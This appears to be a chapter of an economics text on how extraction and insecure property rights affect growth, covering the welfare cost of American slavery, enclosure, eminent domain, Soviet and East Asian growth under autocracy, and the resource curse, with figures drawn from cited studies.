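Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, compare the value of farm work per person in 1860, averaged over adults and children. An enslaved person produced about $60 a year. The owner spent about half of this on the person's food, clothing and shelter and kept the rest. Free people on Southern farms produced about $40 each. Emancipation therefore reduced output by about $20 a year for each person freed, which looks like an economic loss if only output is counted. By one estimate, farm output in the former slave states fell by a third between 1860 and 1880.

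But work also takes effort and time, and it can be dangerous. A free worker can refuse a job if the wage doesn't make up for this burden, so Hornbeck and Logan treat the wage as a measure of it. An enslaved person couldn't refuse, and the burden could far outweigh the value of what the work produced.

They define economic surplus as the value of output minus all the costs of producing it, whoever bears them. If enslavement costs a person c dollars a year, the surplus from that person's work is 60 − c. After emancipation, the same person produces $40 at a cost of $40, so the surplus is zero. Freeing one person therefore raises the surplus by c − 60, which means slavery is inefficient in this sense whenever it costs an enslaved person more than $60 a year.

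The result then depends on c, which nobody can observe directly. After the war, planters had to offer about two and a half times the usual pay to get freed people to work in closely supervised gangs, as they had under slavery, and most still refused. This suggests that c is at least $100 a year. That figure covers only the harder work, so Hornbeck and Logan also tried adding $80 for the loss of control over the rest of a person's time.

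Their main estimate uses the extra pay people require for dangerous jobs. If a worker accepts an extra 1 percent risk of dying this year in return for another year and a half's income, economists say he values his life at 150 times his annual income. For a free person earning $40 a year, this is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 percent interest. The table shows how the result changes with the measure. There were about 4 million enslaved people, and total US output was about $4.2 billion.

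| Measure of the cost to an enslaved person | Cost per year | Gain per person freed | Total gain as a share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labor | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| The same, plus lost control of other time | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Pay that people require for risking death | $420 | $360 | 35% |

The largest figure is based on treating enslavement as roughly equivalent to losing one's life. Hornbeck and Logan point out that many enslaved people risked death to escape and said they would rather die than go back, but they accept that this measure could be too high or too low. The smallest figure is surely too low, because it leaves out whippings and the sale of family members. Even so, it exceeds an earlier estimate of the gains from all the railroads built in America by 1890.

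Slavery could have been efficient by this definition if owners had gained as much as enslaved people lost. Since slavery cost each enslaved person an average of $420 a year, the average price of an enslaved person would have had to be about $5,600. The owners' profit of $30 a year implies a price of about $430, and actual prices averaged around $750, so most of what enslaved people lost benefited no one.

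A new technology can also reduce the surplus while raising output. Hornbeck and Logan give the example of the cotton gin, which made cotton more profitable and so led planters to use more enslaved labor. If each additional enslaved worker lost more than the cotton they produced was worth, the gin reduced the surplus as Hornbeck and Logan measure it.

None of this shows that slavery reduced output. Hornbeck and Logan calculate that it raised output, and national income statistics don't include the gains from emancipation. Slavery could be profitable for owners and still make the whole economy less productive, but only if productivity is measured to include the costs to enslaved people. There is a good case for including them, because economists subtract a free worker's wage when they calculate whether a business creates value, and it would be odd to treat work as costless because someone was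 forced to do it.

Other research suggests that slavery may have reduced output too. In *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) modeled where people lived and worked in 1860. In their model, emancipation lowers farm productivity, as Hornbeck and Logan would expect, but raises total output by 9.1 percent because many freed people move to the North or into manufacturing and services. Free workers lose 0.7 percent of their welfare, and the enslaved gain about 1,200 percent. The gain in output depends on people being able to move to better jobs, and after Reconstruction the Southern states tried hard to stop Black workers from doing so, so the actual gain probably came much more slowly.

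Hoyt Bleakley and Paul Rhode, in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery* (2024), compared counties on either side of the line between free and slave states. Land on the slave side was cheaper, and people farmed less of it. Free workers there earned higher wages, which suggests that employers had to pay them extra to live in a slave society. So besides exploiting enslaved people, slavery may have driven free workers away. This evidence comes from the border region, though, where cotton was much less important than in the Deep South.

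### Do farmers invest more when their land is secure?

Forced labor is an extreme form of extraction. Many people who are free to work as they like still risk losing their land, and studies of these smaller risks can show more precisely how people respond.

In southern Ghana, farmers restore their soil by leaving fields fallow (unplanted) for several years. This investment is risky because much of the land belongs to extended families, whose leaders may give an idle field to someone else. In *The Profits of Power* (2008), Markus Goldstein and Christopher Udry found that farmers in the Akwapim area who held local political office fallowed their land for longer and got substantially larger harvests.

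Officeholders might be better farmers, so Goldstein and Udry also compared different fields farmed by the same person. A farmer invested more in the fields over which he had more secure rights. Skill and wealth can't explain this, because they are the same for all of one farmer's fields. The study covers only a few villages, but unlike comparisons between countries, it shows individual people withholding investment.

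Neighbors can threaten property as much as chiefs can. On the American Plains in the 1870s, settlers could get legal title to their land but had trouble keeping other people's cattle off it, because wood for fences was scarce. After about 1880, barbed wire gave them a cheap way to fence it. *Barbed Wire* (2010), by Richard Hornbeck, compares counties with very little woodland to counties with somewhat more, where the new wire mattered less.

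Between 1880 and 1890, crop productivity rose by about 23 percent more in the counties with the least wood, and farmers there also settled and improved more land. The gains were in crops that roaming cattle could easily ruin, and not in hay, which was less vulnerable. If cheaper fences had helped only by saving farmers money, every crop should have benefited. Land titles were evidently worth much less to farmers who couldn't protect their crops.

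Titles can still matter where people already have physical control of their land. Many economists hoped titles would also help poor people borrow, since a bank can accept a titled house as security for a loan. Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky tested this in *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010). In 1981, squatters occupied land in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires. The government later passed a law to buy the land from its owners and give it to the squatters. Some owners accepted the payment, but others fought the purchase in court for years, so some families received titles while their neighbors had to wait.

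The squatters had no influence over which owners would go to court, so which families got titles was close to random. Families with titles built better houses, had smaller households and kept their children in school longer. But they were only slightly more likely to get a mortgage and no more likely to get other kinds of credit. Secure ownership seems to have encouraged them to invest their own money and effort but done little to help them borrow.

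### Are these results overconfident?

Morgan Kelly's 2019 warning against treating neighbors as separate evidence applies to villages as well as countries. In a follow-up study, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly added simple controls for broad regional trends to about two dozen well-known studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most were no longer statistically significant.

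Kelly's criticism is less damaging to studies that follow places through time. Permanent differences between regions can't explain why Russian provinces with many serfs began to catch up after 1861, or why treeless counties gained when barbed wire arrived. He found that correcting the standard errors tended to make results of this kind more precise and comparisons at a single date less precise. A greater problem for the Russian study is that other reforms or new railways may have helped the same provinces at the same time.

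The mita results are mixed. When Dell lets the background trend vary flexibly with both latitude and longitude, the gap in consumption within 50 kilometers of the boundary is still about 28 percent, but the standard error is so large that there might be no gap. The evidence on stunting is stronger. Among districts right on the boundary, the same method gives an increase of 11.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.9.

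Dell estimates that the share of farmers who sell crops is 7 to 22 percentage points lower in the mita districts, depending on how she draws the trend. The historical gap in haciendas is much more certain, with 10 to 13 fewer per mita district under all three of her main methods. The mita therefore clearly changed who owned the land and probably still harms children's health, but its effect on present incomes is uncertain.

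Lowes and Montero's conclusions about the Congo hold after a standard correction for similarities between neighbors, but their estimates are imprecise. The gap of 1.4 years of schooling has a standard error of 0.64, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no gap to more than two and a half years.

The Java study deals with the problem most directly. Dell and Olken's imaginary factories are in the same region as the real ones, so any broad pattern in the landscape should affect both. Only about one in a thousand of the imaginary maps produced a gap in farm employment as large as the one right beside the real factories. This result is therefore one of the hardest to dismiss as a coincidence of geography, and it is also the one that fits the theory of extraction least well.

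## Can a society grow fast by overriding rights?

The Dutch used Javanese villagers' land and labor to make sugar without asking them. Asking would have taken time, and many would have refused. Any country that wants canals, railways or power lines faces a milder form of this problem, because these projects cross many people's land. The Soviet Union, South Korea and China also had some of the fastest growth of the twentieth century under governments that rarely asked permission.

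### When one owner can stop a canal

Suppose a canal would be worth 100 to the farmers who use its water and would cost 60 to build. It would cross the land of 20 owners, each of whom would lose 1, so building it would produce a net gain of 20. But if every owner can refuse, each has a reason to ask for more than he would lose. If they all demand 2.5, the land costs 50, the project costs 110, and nobody builds it.

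Economists call an owner who blocks a project to get a better price a hold-out. Hold-outs are a bigger problem when a project needs the consent of more owners. If each owner independently has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, a canal across three properties has an 86 percent chance of going ahead, and a canal across twenty has a 36 percent chance.

The usual remedy is eminent domain, the power to make an owner sell at a price that a court or commission sets. At a price of 1.5 each, the land for the canal costs 30, the farmers who build it gain 10, and every owner gains 0.5.

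Rosenthal (1990), in *The Development of Irrigation in Provence, 1700-1860*, found that irrigation in France would have paid about as well in the eighteenth century as it did in the nineteenth. Yet the old monarchy failed to develop it. Authority over eminent domain was split among so many bodies that many groups could hold up a canal. Reforms during the French Revolution made it cheaper to acquire land for canals. Since the returns were similar before and after, a lack of demand for water can't explain the delay. But the Revolution also changed much else, and irrigation is only one kind of project.

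### How Parliament rearranged property

Britain did this without a revolution, because landowners could ask Parliament to change the rules. Family settlements let the current holder of land enjoy its income but usually not sell it or lease it beyond his own lifetime. At their peak, these settlements covered between a quarter and three-quarters of the land in England, according to estimates in Bogart and Richardson (2010), *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain*. In 1766 George Forster Tuffnell, who held land on the edge of London, obtained an act that let him grant 99-year building leases. Without the act, a lease might have ended when Tuffnell died, and few builders would have put up houses on those terms.

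Other acts created companies and trusts to build roads and canals. If a landowner wouldn't agree on a price, the company or trust could ask a commission to set one and make him sell. Together with acts for enclosing farmland, these laws made up more than half of the legislation Parliament passed between 1700 and 1830.

Bogart and Richardson found that Parliament passed more of these acts when borrowing was cheap, as we would expect if it was responding to people who wanted to invest. When the real interest rate fell by about 5 percentage points, Parliament passed about ten more enclosure acts a year. Interest rates had no visible effect on acts that allowed marriages or made foreigners citizens, although Parliament handled those acts in much the same way as the acts on family settlements. This is good evidence that Parliament changed property rights when investors asked, but it doesn't show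 how much faster Britain grew as a result.

After 1688, Parliament stopped kings from taking property, but it spent much of the next century rearranging property rights itself. Owners usually received payment for the rights they lost. Bogart and Richardson conclude that income from property was secure in Britain even though the rights themselves were not.

### Enclosure raised yields and inequality

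Enclosure acts could override the rights of a whole village. In many English parishes, farmers owned strips of land scattered across large open fields. Local people also had customary rights to graze animals after the harvest, cut turf for fuel and dig clay. An enclosure act ended these rights and divided the land into compact private farms.

Enclosing a whole parish required every landowner's agreement unless there was an enclosure act. An act required agreement only from the owners of roughly three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value, so a few large owners could outvote many small ones.

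The parishes that petitioned for enclosure may have been those with the most to gain, so comparing them with others could mislead. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) therefore uses an instrumental variable, the rate at which Parliament had approved petitions from nearby parishes that would have faced a similar committee. Bills often failed because they broke procedural rules, and a committee's strictness about those rules should have affected local harvests only by influencing which parishes got an act.

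By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent. But that figure applies to parishes whose enclosure depended on the committee, and leaves out those that had already enclosed much of their land and would never have applied. Averaged over all parishes, the estimated gain is 75 to 78 percent smaller, or about 10 percent.

Farmers in enclosed parishes planted more turnips and rotated their crops more, both of which restore the soil. In open fields, a farmer who wanted to try these methods needed the cooperation of neighbors with other interests, whose old rights gave them a kind of veto.

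Earlier research found smaller gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 1992 that wheat yields were only 1.9 percent higher in enclosed parishes. Heldring and colleagues reply that many of the "open" parishes in such comparisons were already partly enclosed, which hides some of the benefit. Rents in their own data rose by about 25 percent, which implies a productivity gain of about 7.5 percent. A gain of around a tenth therefore seems a better guide to the average parish than 45 percent.

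Small farmers often did badly from enclosure. It raised the Gini coefficient of land values in a parish by 0.22; the average coefficient was 0.74. Lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences also cost at least £12 an acre. The owner of a 20-acre farm might owe £240, almost five times his annual income, and have to sell. In Barton-upon-Humber, three families owned 63 percent of the parish after enclosure.

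Karl Marx called enclosure robbery. Most historians now think that the commissioners who divided the land followed the law carefully, but some customary rights were hard to prove, and not all of them were compensated. Enclosure was therefore partly a forced sale and partly expropriation. The higher yields came from reorganizing the land, and a fairer division might have raised them just as much. But it would have left less for the large owners, who might then have proposed fewer enclosures.

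### Why did American highways become so expensive?

The reverse happened in the United States, where people gained new ways to obstruct projects. A mile of Interstate highway cost about $8.75 million to build from 1956 to 1969 and about $25 million by the 1980s, in 2016 dollars, according to Brooks and Liscow in *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*. Wages and material prices barely rose, and the increase wasn't due to states leaving the most difficult terrain until last.

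In *Infrastructure Costs* (2021), Brooks and Liscow attribute part of the increase in highway costs to "citizen voice". From 1970, a federal law required environmental reviews of major projects, and in 1971 the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge government decisions in court. Around Detroit, the state built one section of highway I-696 in the 1960s with little opposition. Residents fought another section for decades because it would split a largely Jewish community. The state eventually built that section below ground level, added noise walls and three 700-foot plazas over the road, and hired a rabbi as a consultant. It cost three times as much as the earlier section.

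Nationally, the growth in lawsuits about land use statistically accounts for 38 percent of the rise in costs (the paper's introduction puts it at about a quarter). States with higher incomes didn't spend noticeably more per mile before 1970, but they did afterward, which is consistent with richer residents being better at using the new rules. Brooks and Liscow call this evidence suggestive. Rising incomes and house prices account for about half of the increase, and richer people may simply want better roads.

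Some of the extra spending was probably worthwhile. A noise wall costs about $2 million a mile, but without one the neighbors have to live with the noise, and the cheap highways of the 1960s did them many harms of this kind. But the federal government paid 90 percent of the bill, so the people demanding changes paid for very little of what they asked for. A right to block a project is particularly expensive when the people who hold it can demand improvements at someone else's expense.

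The highways were useful even though they were expensive to build. Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe found in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?* that the price of new lanes more than doubled between 1984 and 2008, but spending per mile driven fell by 10 percent.

### Why is a forced sale different from a seizure?

An owner who can be forced to sell his land still has reason to invest in it if he expects a fair price. If he drains a field and makes it worth 50 more, a fair commission will pay him 50 more for it.

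This works only if the price is fair. Until a reform took effect in 2020, Chinese law based payments for farmland on the value of the crops it had produced. Local governments could then lease the land to developers for far more.

Seizing property outright can also raise output. In 1789 France's revolutionary government confiscated the Catholic Church's land and began to auction it. In *The Effects of Land Redistribution* (2021), Theresa Finley, Raphaël Franck and Noel Johnson found that districts where the Church had owned more land had higher farm productivity in the mid-nineteenth century and had invested more in irrigation. The buyers could reorganize their land sooner than farmers elsewhere. The advantage later faded as other districts sorted out their old property rights without confiscation.

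That is real evidence for overriding rights, but like the boundary comparisons in Peru, it can't measure harm that both sides shared, such as landowners all over France becoming afraid to invest.

### Did Soviet growth depend on force?

The Soviet government seized far more than the French revolutionaries did. In the late 1920s, Joseph Stalin began forcing peasants onto collective farms and taking their grain at low prices, while the state rapidly built heavy industry. Total output in constant prices rose about 72 percent from 1928 to 1939, or about 5 percent a year.

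In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, Robert Allen argues that among countries that were poor in the 1920s, the Soviet Union did better than almost any other except Japan. Consumption per person rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s, mostly because peasants moved to better-paid work in cities. To find out which policies mattered, Allen built a model of the Soviet economy and added the policies one at a time.

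| Policies in the model | Output in 1939 |
|---|---|
| Investment as in the 1920s, and firms hire only workers who produce at least their wage | 240.6 |
| The same, with much more investment in heavy industry | 290.3 |
| The same, but the state covers the losses of firms that hire more workers | 348.3 |
| The same, with collective farms and forced grain deliveries | 364.6 |

In the third row, peasants still have their own farms and sell their crops freely, as they did for most of the 1920s. Forcing them onto collective farms adds only about 5 percent to output, and this gain is doubtful because the full model overshoots actual output in 1939 by nearly 6 percent. Collectivization also led peasants to slaughter their animals instead of handing them over. Farm output collapsed, and the famine of 1932–33 killed millions of people.

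Allen argues that industry could grow so fast because the countryside had far more workers than it needed. Moving them into factories raised output even when the factories were badly run. *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2014) also finds that this movement was the main source of growth. About 30 percent of the labor force left farming in twelve years. But the paper finds that productivity in both farming and industry was well below its trend under the tsars.

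They also ask why so few people had left farming earlier. Under the tsars, anyone founding a joint-stock company needed the ruler's special permission, and cartels dominated industries such as steel, oil and coal. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that these barriers held back industry more than the village communes that restricted peasants' movement. In their model, removing the monopolies and leaving everything else as it was in 1913 produces at least a third more manufacturing output than the Soviet Union achieved.

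This counterfactual is hard to check because no Russian government tried it. Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* quotes a comparison with Allen's work in which the Soviet economy outperforms a continuation of tsarist policies "only slightly". Allen is more pessimistic about what the tsars would have achieved. But both sides think Russia could have industrialized rapidly without collectivization, so Soviet growth is weak evidence that robbing peasants speeds up growth.

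The growth didn't last either. It was slowing by 1970, and output per person had stopped rising by 1985. Allen attributes this partly to the end of surplus labor. Once almost everyone had a job, the planners kept adding machines, but there were too few extra workers to run them. In *Farm to Factory*, Allen also blames military spending and wasteful investment.

### How did South Korea and China grow without democracy?

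South Korea is a stronger example of growth under authoritarian rule. Its income per head rose from less than 10 percent of the American level in 1960 to more than 70 percent today, according to Johnson (2025) in *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity*. Park Chung-hee, a general who had taken power in a coup, ruled for most of the first two decades of this growth. The country has been a robust democracy only since the 1980s.

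Park's government suppressed unions, controlled the banks and gave cheap loans to firms that exported. It also took from investors. In August 1972 Park ordered a three-year freeze on repayments of informal loans to businesses and cut the interest on them to 16.2 percent a year, less than half of what many lenders had been charging. The economy continued to grow quickly. The freeze and rate cut gave lenders good reason to be wary, but the state-controlled banks could supply much of the credit that industry needed.

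Yet most South Koreans could keep much of what they earned. Around 1950 the government had made landlords sell land to their tenants, paying the landlords in bonds that inflation soon made nearly worthless. This was harsh on the landlords, but it turned a large part of the rural population into landowners. Factory owners who met their export targets kept their profits. North Korea, also a dictatorship, allowed hardly any private enterprise, and most of its people are still very poor.

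Glaeser and colleagues argued in 2004 that a country can grow fast before its people have a say in politics. The two Koreas are good evidence for this, and for the claim that growth under a dictatorship depends on what it lets people keep.

China began its rapid growth by giving economic freedoms back. After 1978, the Communist Party let households farm their own plots and sell what was left after meeting their quotas. Justin Yifu Lin's *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992) attributes about half of the growth in farm output from 1978 to 1984 to this change. Households still didn't own the land, but they could keep the gains from working harder.

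Local officials also had reasons to protect businesses. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, found that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion if their provinces grew faster. This would give an official something like Olson's "encompassing interest", since robbing investors would hurt his career. But Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no reward for growth in the party's senior ranks, where connections mattered more.

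Officials could also profit personally from helping a business. In *Special Deals with Chinese Characteristics* (2020), Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song describe how local governments helped favored private firms get land, permits and protection from competitors. Officials were limited in how much they could take because firms could move to another city. This gave many investors some security without independent courts.

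Informal protection can end suddenly. *Why Nations Fail* describes how Dai Guofang started building a huge steelworks with local support. In 2004 the central government stopped the project and had him arrested. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that his real offense was competing with state-backed firms without permission from high enough in the party.

### Can such a country lead, or only catch up?

In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a country with extractive political institutions can grow by moving people from farms into factories and adopting technology that others have already invented. Eventually it needs new technology of its own, which people who would lose income or power from it have reason to block. They expected China's growth to fade unless its politics changed.

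Artificial intelligence is a difficult case for this view. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are only some months behind the strongest public American ones, and the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese. A country that could only copy would find it hard to stay this close in a field that changes every month, even though each new American model shows what is possible and researchers publish many of their methods. The remaining gap isn't clear evidence for this view either, since the United States restricts sales of its best chips to China.

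China's record counts against the claim that authoritarian states can't innovate near the technological frontier. But China's income per head is still about a third of America's, so its record doesn't yet refute the claim that such states can't lead across a whole economy.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found one reason for China's success. After protests, local governments bought more of this technology, which helped them prevent further unrest. The firms that won contracts produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary customers, and became more likely to export.

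This technology protected the rulers' power, so they had no political reason to resist it. The government also paid the firms and didn't need to rob the inventors. The people who lost were those it watched, who couldn't easily keep their faces off camera. The result therefore applies best to technologies that rulers want, and much less to inventions that would help people organize against them.

### Do autocracies grow faster on average?

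Three famous successes can't show what usually happens. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson compared 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, and their incomes might have recovered anyway, so the economists adjusted for each country's income over the previous four years. They estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 percent over 25 years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

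Later analyses mostly agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Shuowen Chen, Victor Chernozhukov and Iván Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel Metrics*, corrected a statistical bias and found a substantially larger long-run effect. Markus Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect vary between countries and found an average gain of around 10 percent. Kosuke Imai, In Song Kim and Erik Wang (2023), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data*, found little benefit in the first few years after a country became democratic, but a clear loss after a democracy became an autocracy.

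These studies rely on official figures, which autocrats can exaggerate. Luis Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported growth with the brightness of their lights at night, measured by satellite. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 percent. An autocracy that grew by 4 percent a year would then report 5.4 percent, and after 20 years its reported income would be about 31 percent too high.

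Martinez still found the gap after allowing for many differences, such as in industry, that could make light a different guide to output in autocracies. The gap was missing in countries poor enough to qualify for cheap World Bank loans and appeared once they no longer qualified, as one would expect if governments exaggerate only when looking richer doesn't reduce their aid.

China's reward system also tempts officials to exaggerate growth. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019) uses tax records to estimate that official growth was nearly 2 percentage points a year too high after the 2008 financial crisis. Even with that correction, China grew very fast. Exaggeration makes autocracies look better on average, but it can't account for the rapid growth of China or South Korea.

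Growth also depends more on who is in charge in an autocracy than in a democracy. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Growth tended to change, for better or worse, after the death of an autocrat, but not after the death of a democratic leader. People who give up their rights in the hope of growing fast under a leader like Park may instead get one like Mobutu.

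### Which rights slowed growth?

Growth slowed when many owners could each veto a change. These vetoes delayed irrigation in France, kept English farmers from trying new methods, and probably made American roads more expensive. A government could remove the vetoes and still compensate the owners, so growth didn't require making anyone's property insecure.

There is much less evidence that protecting property from seizure held growth back. The Soviet Union gained little or nothing from collectivizing its peasants, and China's farms improved when families could keep more of their crops. The best evidence that such protection did slow growth comes from the French Church's land and South Korea's informal loans. In both cases, the government took existing wealth from people whose future cooperation it largely didn't need.

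## What happens when rulers do not need their people?

France's revolutionary government could seize the Church's land because other people were ready to buy and farm it. Some rulers need almost none of the people they govern and can treat them the same way. An offshore oil field earns money whether or not the people on shore work hard, and settlers who bring their own families to farm a valley may not need the people already living there. In the model of the tax-collecting ruler, this is roughly the case where output hardly depends on inputs that people supply willingly.

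### How does oil money change what a ruler can afford?

A resource rent is what a resource earns beyond the cost of producing it. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to produce, including a normal profit for the company, and sells for $80, the rent is $60. A government that owns the oil can collect most of this rent without asking its citizens for anything.

In the earlier model, a ruler who taxed his subjects at the best rate collected 25 a year, and he would lose all of it if he ruined them. Suppose he also gets 200 a year from oil. Ruining his subjects would now cost him only a ninth of his income, and staying in power is worth nine times as much as before. He can more easily afford to block a railway or arrest a successful merchant if he thinks doing so will keep him in power.

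Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, describe how oil income protects autocrats. Because this large income doesn't come from taxes, the government can keep taxes low and spending high, so fewer people demand a say in how they are governed. It can also pay soldiers well enough that they will suppress those who do.

If this is right, rulers' hold on power should weaken as oil production declines. Andersen and colleagues studied 36 countries where production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in much of the world, so they also measured each country against the general trend among these oil producers. Relative to that trend, democracy scores rose by about 9 points out of 100 over 15 years. Government revenue fell, and protests for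 democracy became more common. However, the countries whose production peaked after 1980 merely stopped falling further behind countries without oil.

*Oil and Democracy in Russia* (Treisman, 2010) found that where an oil industry is already established, even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on the political regime. Losing oil money may still weaken a ruler more than extra oil money strengthens him, because he has to cut spending that people have come to expect. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the wider research, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

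Colombia offers a more controlled test, because its towns receive both property taxes and oil royalties. Each year a national agency revalues the property in some towns, which raises their tax revenue. Royalties rise and fall with the world oil price. Neither change depends much on how well the mayor governs. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, found that extra tax revenue improved school enrollment and water quality at least ten times as much as the same amount of extra royalties. The royalties had essentially no effect on either, although the law reserved them for services like these. Higher royalties made it more likely that a national watchdog would find the mayor guilty of misconduct and remove him.

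Colombian mayors are elected, so oil money can weaken accountability in a democracy too. Martínez thinks voters pay closer attention to money that comes out of their own pockets, but his direct evidence, from protests over public services, is too weak to confirm this. He also cites research on Norwegian towns, where hydroelectric income reduced the efficiency of public spending less than other extra revenue did, so unearned money apparently does not always lead to waste.

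### Do natural resources slow growth?

The resource curse is the finding that income from natural resources can go with worse government and slower growth, though its extent is disputed. (Some writers on AI now fear an "intelligence curse" that would work in a similar way.) Many economists once attributed the slow growth to exchange rates, because oil exports push up the value of a country's currency and make it harder for its factories to sell abroad. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argued that it matters more whether institutions reward people for producing wealth or for grabbing it.

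To illustrate their argument, suppose 100 business owners each earn 10 from production, and a mine yields rents of 500. If they all keep producing, each also gets 5 of the rents, for a total of 15. Now suppose one owner closes his factory to lobby, bribe or fight for rents full time, and this gets him three times a producer's share of the rents. He ends up with about 15, so he gains nothing by switching.

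If the rents double to 1,000, a producer gets 20 in total, but the first grabber gets about 30. Other owners then start grabbing too, and each factory that closes leaves the rest with fewer customers. In this model, the country ends up poorer than it was before the rents doubled. With better institutions, grabbers would get a smaller share and everyone would keep producing, so the extra 500 would make the country richer. A country with more rents therefore needs better institutions to keep owners producing.

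Mehlum and colleagues tested this with data on 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They rated institutions from 0 to 1, using measures such as the rule of law, corruption and the risk of expropriation, and measured resources by the share of raw materials exports in national income in 1970. In their main regression, the effect of resources on annual growth is −14.34 + 15.40 × (institutional quality). For a country that scores 0.4, a resource share 10 percentage points higher is associated with annual growth about 0.8 percentage points lower. The effect reaches zero at a score of 0.93, and only 15 of the countries score that high.

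Taken literally, this means that resources slowed growth in most of the world, including many countries with fairly good institutions. But 15.40 has a standard error of about 6.4, so the threshold is very uncertain. A simpler comparison suggests a much lower threshold. Among the 42 countries with the most resource exports, resources were associated with slower growth in the half with worse institutions. They had no clear relationship with growth in the better half, which included Gabon, Cameroon and Venezuela. There is reasonably good evidence that better institutions weaken the resource curse, but the evidence on how good they have to be is poor.

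There may not be a general resource curse. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2015) collected 402 estimates from 33 studies. About 40 percent were negative and statistically significant, 20 percent were positive and significant, and the rest showed no clear effect. The average effect was negligible after allowing for journals' preference for certain results. The paper also found that good institutions make a curse less likely, as Mehlum and colleagues had argued. *The Paradox of Plenty* (Dauvin and Guerreiro, 2016), a larger review of 69 studies, found a "soft curse" in developing countries.

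Part of the disagreement comes from how economists measure resources. Suppose two countries each earn $1,000 per person from copper. The first also earns $9,000 per person from other work, and the second only $1,000, so copper provides 10 percent of income in the first and 50 percent in the second. The second country looks rich in resources mainly because it earns so little from other work. Viguié (2026), in *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, compared such shares with production per person as measures of resources, using data from 1970 to 2019 on minerals that modern industry needs. He found no robust curse, and concluded that the apparent negative effect of a large share was mostly due to this kind of reverse causation.

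### Norway, Botswana and Equatorial Guinea

Even if resources don't slow growth, most people may get little from them. The table uses approximate World Bank and United Nations figures for the early 2020s, with incomes adjusted for price differences.

| Country | Main resource | Income per head | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oil and gas | $100,000 | 2 |
| Botswana | Diamonds | $18,000 | 40 |
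| Equatorial Guinea | Oil and gas | $18,000 | 75 |

Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea, in central Africa, in a coup in 1979. The country was very poor until companies found large oil fields off its coast in the 1990s. By 2008 its income per head was more than twice Botswana's, yet more than one child in ten died before the age of five, about twice the rate in Botswana. The income figure includes the profits of foreign oil companies, so it overstates what the population received. The government's share of the oil money could still have paid for far better clinics and water supplies, but its oil income did not depend on keeping children alive.

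Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966. Its first government gave mineral rights to the nation instead of individual tribes before diamond mining began. Diamonds came to provide about 40 percent of national income, and according to Mehlum and colleagues, Botswana had the fastest growth in the world after 1965. It also suffered one of the worst HIV epidemics anywhere, and in 2002 its government began to offer free treatment. The epidemic makes Botswana's lead over Equatorial Guinea in child survival more impressive.

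Norway had parliamentary government and independent courts long before companies found oil there in 1969. It taxes oil profits heavily and saves much of the money in a national fund. Norwegians also pay high taxes, so the government still depends on them.

Too many people had a veto in the cases of I-696 and Provence, whereas hardly anyone had one in Equatorial Guinea. Comparing three countries can't prove that institutions made the difference, particularly as Norway was already fairly rich and well educated when it found oil. But Botswana and Norway show that a government with large rents can spend them on its people. In both countries, voters and courts had some power over the government before it received the money.

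### Even oil needs investors

Even a ruler who doesn't need most of his people needs someone to find and drill for oil. Oil-bearing rock doesn't stop at national borders, so economists can compare drilling in similar geology under different governments. Cust and Harding (2020) did this for 88 countries from 1966 to 2010 in *Institutions and the Location of Oil Exploration*. They considered only drilling done after the borders and institutions were in place, so the oil industry couldn't have shaped either. Near borders, companies drilled more than twice as much on the side with better institutions.

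In an earlier version of the study, Cust and Harding (2017) estimated a gap of only 36 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. They checked that oil-bearing basins were equally common on both sides and that companies that drilled were about equally likely to find something. Investors' fears aren't the only explanation, because some governments turn investors away. Mexico, for example, banned foreign companies from drilling between 1938 and 2013.

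Oil companies have good reason to be careful, because their investments are vulnerable to hold-up. A company may spend billions on wells and pipelines that it can't move if the government later demands better terms. In 2006, Shell had to sell control of a huge gas project on the Russian island of Sakhalin to the state-controlled firm Gazprom after an environmental agency threatened the project's license.

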